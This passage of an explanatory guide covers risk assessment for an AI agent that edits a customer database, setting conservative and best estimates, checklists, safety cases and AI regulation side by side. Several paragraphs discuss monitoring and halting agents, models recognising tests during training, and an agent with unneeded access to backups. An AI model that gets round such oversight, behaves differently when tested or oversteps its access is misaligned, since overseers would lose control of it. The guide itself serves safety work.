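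Assessors can also treat extreme cases separately. The Safety Case Forum describes 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste, of which the most active had about a hundred times the average activity. Analysts can give the top 1% their own assessment and extra protections instead of assuming that every consignment is that dangerous. The company could likewise assess bulk changes separately and add protections for them.

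### How exaggeration distorts priorities

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, argue that in practice pessimistic assumptions overstate some risks more than others, which can put the risks in the wrong order. They were writing about how US agencies estimated cancer risks, often by choosing the more alarming assumption at each step. If a risk is the product of five factors and an agency doubles each one, the estimate is 32 times too high. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but the agency overstates A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and the agency regulates the less dangerous substance more strictly.

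The database has a similar problem. Suppose, as before, that one destructive error in ten concerns a customer who hasn't logged in for a month, so that no alarm reaches the engineer, and that half of these deletions go unnoticed until the backups have expired:

| Losses a year | Best estimate | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who logged in during the past month | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| Customers who did not | 0.18 | 3.1 |
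| Total | 0.2 | 5.8 |

Customers without a recent login account for about eight times as many losses as the others on the best estimates, but the two groups look almost equally important on the conservative values. The engineer can't help the inactive customers in either case, but the conservative values hide the difference because they are based on the assumption that she can't help anyone.

Nichols and Zeckhauser would base decisions on the expected value, which weights each possible risk by its probability. Suppose someone has to choose between a chemical with a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer and another that is probably harmless but has a 5% chance of posing a 1 in 1,000 risk. The second looks worse in a worst-case comparison, but its expected risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of the first.

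Their evidence that such distortions lead to bad decisions is weaker than their arithmetic. Their main example is the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1985 decision to reduce lead in petrol. Critics warned that this would increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. The agency had estimated the risk from benzene much more cautiously than the risk from lead, but benzene still looked less dangerous, and the agency went ahead. The US workplace safety agency also objected, in a letter titled *Risk Assessment at OSHA*, that it had used best estimates, not upper bounds.

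### What nuclear regulators changed

US nuclear regulators had a similar problem with their rules for emergency cooling. According to *Historical perspectives of BEPU research in US*, the conservative methods they prescribed in 1974 provided safety margins but imposed economic and operational penalties. In the Federal Register (1988), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission called the old methods "highly conservative" and said that fuel in a real accident would stay much cooler than those methods predicted. It warned that inaccurate calculations could lead to worse cooling systems and operating procedures, as well as more expensive electricity.

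The commission therefore allowed plants to use realistic models if they also calculated the uncertainty. It did not require a further fixed margin because the uncertainty calculation already provided a margin. It also let plants keep using the old methods, reasoning that large pipe breaks were so improbable that the choice of method had little effect on the risk to the public.

The regulators could make this change because they had years of experiments to draw on. The company has 1,000 trials of its agent and at most a few dozen drills. It can follow the same principle, but it has to justify each less cautious assumption with data, starting with the values that are easiest to measure.

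### When extra margin is justified

Some of the uncertainty comes from the tail of the distribution, the rare and extreme values that assessors know least about. Finkel (1989), in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas, in 5,000 Pennsylvania homes. The average level was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about one home in five exceeded it, because a few very high readings pulled up the average. In a very skewed distribution, the mean can exceed the 95th percentile. For a lognormal distribution, this happens once the 95th percentile is more than about 220 times the median.

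An expected value accounts for such a tail only if the assessor knows its shape. Extra margin is therefore reasonable when data are scarce. It is also reasonable when a slightly worse value would have much worse consequences, as when the engineer takes 31 minutes instead of 29. It isn't reasonable when data contradict the cautious value. If the company's logs show 200 changes a day, the assessor has no reason to assume 600 for an ordinary day. Finkel likewise defends statistical upper bounds but not worst-case exposures that reliable data could refute.

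The 99.8th percentile figure also assumes that the factors are independent. If they always rise and fall together, multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives the 95th percentile of the product, so combining the cautious estimates adds no extra caution. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of each pair, multiplying them gives about the 98th percentile. At the company, the same staff may have written the trials for the agent, the tests for the checker and the plan for the drills. If they underestimated how messy real requests are, all three estimates are too optimistic. In that case, the conservative result of three losses a year is closer to the true 95th percentile than 0.44 is.

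Failures that the assessor has left out make the estimate too low. In the database example, adding the inactive customers raised the best estimate about eightfold. The margin in the conservative result was large enough to cover that increase, but the result didn't show that the company needed another alarm. The possibility of omitted failures is a good reason to keep some margin, but assessors still need to look for them. The Safety Case Forum also warns that people may cite the same margin in answer to one new problem after another until none of it is left. The register should therefore record what each margin is meant to cover.

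Extra caution is most convincing when the possible loss is large and permanent and waiting does little harm. If the company postpones the agent for a month to run drills, it loses a month of tidier records, but it can't recover a deleted record that has no copy. Even then, Nichols and Zeckhauser would put the caution in the decision instead of the estimate. People pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 risk of fire, although the expected loss is only $100, and they don't need to pretend that a fire is certain. Likewise, the managers can set a stricter limit for permanent losses without changing the probabilities.

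Finkel argues that best estimates also contain judgements about which mistakes matter more. The Safety Case Forum describes a nuclear company whose worst-case doses were about 200 times its best estimates. When the company reviewed its assumptions, it found that the best estimates were already conservative. Best estimates can also be too optimistic. One analyst learned that a building had had two fires in ten years, accepted that the staff had since prevented any more, and entered a frequency of one fire in 10,000 years.

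### When caution points both ways

A cautious error rate can lead managers to demand more approvals, and approval fatigue may then undo the benefit. Suppose the reviewer misses 60% of wrong changes when she spreads her 50 minutes over all 200 changes, but only 10% when she checks just the day's five deletions and merges carefully. If those five include 80% of the destructive errors, careful review misses 28% of all destructive errors:

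0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

Reviewers who check every change miss 60% of the destructive errors. Carefully reviewing only the changes on a list of dangerous ones catches more, as long as the list covers more than 44% of the destructive errors. The miss rates are invented, so the company would need to measure its own.

Halting the agent can also do damage. To merge two records for the same customer, the agent might copy the orders from one to the other and then delete the first. If the engineer halts it between these steps, the customer has two records with the same orders and may receive two bills. If the agent deletes the first record before adding its orders to the other, halting it between the steps could lose the orders.

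With three false alarms a day, an engineer who halts the agent at every alarm does so needlessly about 1,100 times a year. On the best estimates, she prevents about 0.16 losses a year. If more than one needless halt in 7,000 permanently destroys a record, halting the agent causes more losses than it prevents. The company can avoid these losses by making the database carry out each merge completely or not at all.

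Pessimistic assumptions have caused problems in the nuclear industry too. The Safety Case Forum describes a tank that designers fitted with four cooling coils to cope with the hottest liquid. The coils cooled the liquid too much, so operators shut two of them down. A later review found that an unused coil could leak and fill with radioactive liquid, which could flow out past the shielding when somebody reopened the coil. At another site, staff installed a radiation lock to keep people away from passing fuel, but the fuel's radiation was too weak to trigger it. Extra inspections can also expose maintenance workers to more radiation than the inspections prevent.

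### Precaution about what a model can do

AI developers must choose safeguards for a new model before they fully understand what it can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classes dangerous capabilities as High or Critical and requires stronger safeguards at each level. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risks without definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level. In February 2026, it did the same with GPT-5.3-Codex for hacking. Similarly, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025 because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them.

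A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote of the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described its evidence as preliminary. After further tests, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that it now believed the model met the threshold. It released Astra two days later with stronger protections.

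OpenAI used the worst-case assumption sensibly, acting on it while collecting evidence and then replacing it with a finding. But one case can't show how often such precautions turn out to be unnecessary. "Cannot rule out" can also describe anything from a remote possibility to a near certainty. Using the phrase as a reason to switch on safeguards doesn't compound the pessimism, but treating the capability as certain and then multiplying it by worst-case values for the attackers and the defences would.

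The precautions have drawbacks. Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. Axios reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work and interrupt long-running agent tasks, even ones unrelated to security. For the company with the database, such interruptions would be another cause of half-finished merges.

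OpenAI has since gone further. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company rated GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, as Critical and released it only to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, explains that the company now requires stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training and accepts slower releases as a result. It also trains its most advanced models without live internet access, because it can't yet fully rely on their behaviour to prevent harm. In a risk assessment, this amounts to giving the models' behaviour only partial credit as a safeguard.

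On 30 November OpenAI called on all leading developers to show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). That would put the burden of proof on the developer, so uncertainty about the safeguards would be a reason to wait.

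For the database, a Critical rating matters when the assessor decides what the agent can reach, because withholding a permission protects less against a model that can find unknown security flaws. The rating doesn't measure how often an agent will delete the wrong customer's record.

### Comparing the results with a limit

The managers should write down the limit on the risk they will tolerate before they see any results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them. They also need to state whether the limit already includes a margin for permanent losses. If it does, comparing it with a very conservative result counts the same caution twice.

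The assessor then reports the best estimate and the conservative result side by side. If both are below the limit, the managers can approve the agent. If both are above it, the company needs to change the agent or its protections. For the database, the best estimate is 0.2 losses a year and the conservative result is 5.8. The limit is 0.5, so the decision depends on the assumptions.

Next, the assessor finds which assumption contributes most to the gap by changing one best estimate at a time to its conservative value. Changing the error rate alone raises the total from 0.2 to 1.2. Changing the assumption about the checker alone raises it to 0.57, and changing the one about the engineer alone raises it to 0.35. The error rate now matters most, but the engineer mattered slightly more when the calculation included only customers with recent logins, because she could help all of them.

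Effort is best spent where better evidence could change the decision, which isn't always on the largest contributor. Tripling the clean trials to 3,000 would cut the conservative total from 5.8 to 1.9. Twenty clean drills alone would cut it to 3.4. Doing both would cut it to about 1.2, which is still above the limit because of the assumption that half of the wrongly deleted inactive customers go unnoticed.

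The company could page the engineer whenever the agent deletes an inactive customer. But the agent does this often as part of its job, and the false alarms would soon wear her out. A better alarm would go off only if the billing system still lists a current contract for the deleted customer. If this alarm catches every wrong deletion of an inactive customer, those deletions become no riskier than other wrong deletions. With 20 clean drills as well, the conservative total falls to 0.43. The managers can then approve the agent without settling whether the conservative values were too pessimistic.

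## How this differs from checklist compliance

The managers could approve the agent because the conservative estimate fell below their limit. Many companies decide more quickly, by confirming that they have every control on a required list. Unlike a risk assessment, this checklist doesn't estimate how likely a control is to fail when the company needs it, or what else is likely to fail at the same time.

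Suppose the company's list has four boxes. It can tick all of them whether it should expect one loss in 40 years or 61 a year:

| Box | Best estimate | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tested | 0.1 destructive errors a day | 0.6 a day |
| Checker installed | Misses 10% of them | Misses 28% |
| Engineer on call | Late 13.6% of the time | Always late |
| Backup made | Fails 5% of the time | Always fails, because the agent damaged it first |
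| **Losses a year** | **0.025** | **61** |

Staff can truthfully tick the boxes even in the unfavourable case, because they tested the agent and the backup runs every midnight. The login service that the checker and the engineer share isn't on the list, because it isn't a protection. Lists like this give each protection its own line, so a cause that disables two of them can easily go unnoticed.

A better checklist would be closer to a risk assessment. For example, the item "backup made" could become "somebody restored a record this month from storage that the agent's login cannot open". But somebody first has to work out that the login matters, which takes at least a rough assessment.

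### What the current rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of requirement. Its risk management rules cover systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement. *Article 9*, on the European Commission's official website, requires providers to estimate the risks and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The overall figure matters because small risks add up. Ten hazards that each cause 0.1 losses a year together cause one loss a year, twice the limit for the database.

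Providers must also test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand. This goes well beyond a checklist, but the article doesn't specify the thresholds or how to estimate risk. A provider who chose "completes 95% of tasks" as a threshold would learn nothing about destructive errors. The authorities could object, because the thresholds have to suit the system's purpose.

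The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, is closer to a list of controls. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to monitor it, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The article requires effective oversight in proportion to the risk, but sets no response time or success rate. If staff usually took an hour to reach the stop button, the company would have to argue about what "effectively" means.

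The overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A training course might satisfy this requirement, but it wouldn't show whether a reviewer still catches errors after approving hundreds of correct changes. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks are important because a second reviewer who follows the first adds little.

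Neither article applies yet. The Council of the European Union (2026) and the European Parliament postponed both, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. The articles probably wouldn't cover the database agent anyway, because tidying customer records is not one of the high-risk uses. They probably would cover the same agent if it sorted job applications.

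The Act's rules for general-purpose models, on which many agents run, took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that follows the Act, gives these dates in its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, but doing so is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's own text as quoted in the institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

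The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models, and its chairs expected it to cover about 5 to 15 developers. Under Measure 3.3, developers must model each systemic risk (broadly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models) with methods that are at least "state-of-the-art". Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define the phrase and that experts don't agree on what it means for AI.

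Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of probability and severity, but allows a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. If a developer adds a safeguard and the risk remains "moderate", readers can't tell whether it fell by 10% or by 90%. Other parts of the chapter require something closer to a full assessment. Developers must include a safety margin in case people bypass or disable the safeguards. They must also explain in writing why the risk is acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold, much like the last column of the company's register.

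ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a widely used voluntary standard for how organisations manage AI, and companies can be certified against it. Certified companies must assess the consequences and, where applicable, the likelihood of their AI risks, and compare their controls with a reference list of 38. The certificate covers the company's management system, so it doesn't show that a particular agent is safe enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for EU and Californian law, cites the standard as one influence on its approach.

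The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups desirable outcomes under four headings, "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage", and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. In January 2026 NIST asked the public for information on securing AI agents, and in February it launched an initiative on standards for them, but neither step placed new duties on companies.

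| Text | Controls or process | Estimate of the risk | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Risk management and testing | Required, method open | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People who can monitor, override and stop the system | Not required | Same dates |
| Code of Practice, Measures 3.3 and 3.4 | Scenarios and risk modelling | Required, but words are enough | Voluntary, under rules already in force |
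| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system and reference list of controls | Required, on the company's own criteria | Voluntary |
| NIST framework | Outcomes under four headings | Recommended, with no set limit | Voluntary |

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 provides for audits of AI developers. An auditor can use records to check whether a developer followed its own safety plan, but judging whether the plan was good enough takes an assessment. If an audit only checks whether the plan was followed, a developer with a weak plan could pass every year.

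### What checklists do well

Checklists are cheap, and people who use the same one usually agree. Two auditors can both see whether a company has a backup, but two risk assessors with the same 1,000 error-free trials may give best estimates of the error rate that differ by a factor of two because they use different statistical conventions. A customer can also compare ten suppliers' checklists in an afternoon, which is much harder to do with risk assessments if each supplier defines the loss differently.

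Checklists also catch omissions. The best-known evidence comes from surgery. In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania, introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). Surgical teams went through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. The items included confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics on time and counting the instruments. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported the results in 2009:

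| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,733 | 3,955 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Patients with complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |

The hospitals had no control group, so other changes during the year may have contributed. The teams also knew that researchers were watching them.

A much larger study in Ontario found no significant effect. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before and after 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. The 95% confidence interval for deaths ran from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise. The checklist may therefore have saved some lives in Ontario, but the result is hard to reconcile with a reduction close to the halving in the WHO study.

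Researchers disagree about the reasons. Ontario's hospitals started with a lower death rate and may already have been taking most of the checklist's steps, which would have left less to gain. They had to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported using one in nearly every operation. Such reports can't show whether a team stopped to talk through each item or filled in the form afterwards. Neither study can separate these explanations.

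For the database, a checklist would help most with steps that people forget. One item could require staff to list everything the agent's login can access and remove whatever it doesn't need. That might take an hour and would reveal the unintended access to the backup folder. Under the conservative values, removing this access cuts the losses from 61 a year to three. The checklist would do little about a checker that misses the same errors as the agent, because a forgotten step doesn't cause that problem.

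### Safety cases

The usual alternative to a checklist is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Readers can challenge the evidence or the reasoning that connects it to the main claim.

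For the database, the main claim might be that the agent will cause no more than 0.5 unrecoverable deletions a year. The argument would cover the agent's error rate, the checker, the engineer and the backup, and explain why they are unlikely to fail together. The evidence would include the 1,000 trials and the 20 drills. The case would also have to state its limits, such as the model version and the 200 changes a day.

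Stating the assumptions behind an estimate makes gaps easier to find. With the new alarm and 20 clean drills, the conservative estimate was 0.43 losses a year. That figure assumes that the backup fails 5% of the time, but staff have restored from it only once. With the upper bound of 95% instead, the estimate would be about eight losses a year. A checklist entry of "backup tested" would have hidden this problem. The managers should therefore ask for more test restores before they rely on the 0.43.

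AI developers have begun to adopt the idea. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. It did not propose requiring a full safety case, which it called "an aspirational north star", and acknowledged that making one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

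The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the accompanying guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the models. They recommend records that agents can't alter, limits on how often a model may recognise a test before training has to stop, and an alert that notifies a person and automatically pauses the affected run. The automatic pause is useful because it works even if the person responds late. To turn these practices into a safety case, a developer would still have to argue that they are sufficient for a particular model.

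By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases. At each stage, it checks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, which is what an assessment should check. OpenAI's own safety group may review the answer, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board, so outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

A safety case can itself become a box-ticking exercise. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. The company was supposed to look for this kind of hazard, which had been part of the design for decades.

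Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), found that the safety case was full of errors and that better work could have prevented the accident. Most of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ, which was supposed to provide independent advice, did not check the work properly.

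Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, with more of the work done by the people who operate the equipment. He proposed calling them "risk cases". The new name might help a little, since someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The company could go further by asking someone who had no part in the assessment to find a sequence of failures that the assessment missed. Managers should also see how many hazards are still open before they read the conclusion.

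The company's staff could also come to trust the database agent just because it has run for a few years without a loss, as people trusted the Nimrod.

### What developers disclose

A company that buys an agent needs evidence from the developer, and often can't get it. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which university researchers published in February 2026, recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public. The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had their own system card (a report on a system's abilities, risks and tests).

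Developers may have run tests without publishing them, so these figures measure disclosure, not safety. But a buyer can't responsibly tick "agent tested" based on an unpublished test, let alone take an error rate from it. If the developer has published a system card for the underlying model only, the buyer still doesn't know how the model behaves with the agent's tools and permissions.

Buyers can ask for more information before they sign a contract. The database company would want to know what counted as an error in the tests, how many trials there were, which model version the developer used, and which safeguards were on. If the supplier only answers "we test extensively", the company has nothing to put in the register. The assessor should then use results from the company's own trials, or a worst-case value until the company has run some.

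### Using both

The two approaches work best in sequence. The company starts with a checklist of known controls, because estimating how fast the engineer halts the agent is pointless if she has no control that halts it. Once the basic protections exist, the assessor works out whether they are sufficient. The results then provide better items for the checklist:

| Item | The company ticks it if | Reason |
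|---|---|---|
| Agent | The model version, instructions and tools are the same as in the trials | The error rate applies only to what staff tested |
| Checker | It blocks every change when staff disconnect the billing system | Otherwise one outage could disable the checker and the engineer together |
| Engineer | She finished all of the last 20 unannounced drills within 30 minutes | The managers' limit requires at least 17 |
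| Backup | The last 59 test restores worked, from storage the agent can't open | This supports the assumed failure rate of 5% |
| Contract alarm | It went off this week for an invented customer with a current contract | Without it, wrong deletions of inactive customers may go unnoticed |

Each item now tests whether a protection works well enough to justify the number in the calculation. The list still takes little effort to use. A program could run one test restore every night and complete 59 in about two months, and an employee with no training in statistics could check the results.

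A failed item also has a clear consequence. If the engineer is late for a drill, the assumption behind her credit no longer holds, and the managers can suspend the agent's permission to delete while the assessor recalculates. The managers decided whether one late response matters when they set the pass mark, so they don't have to debate it after the drill.

The checklist covers only the dangers that somebody has put on it. Wisakanto and colleagues designed their assessment method to combine scenarios that assessors think up with results from benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company can do this on a small scale by reviewing every incident and near miss for causes that the trees leave out. If a new marketing agent starts writing to the customer table, for example, all five items may still pass. Somebody has to reopen the assessment, work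 out what the second agent could do to the first, and add a line to the checklist if needed.
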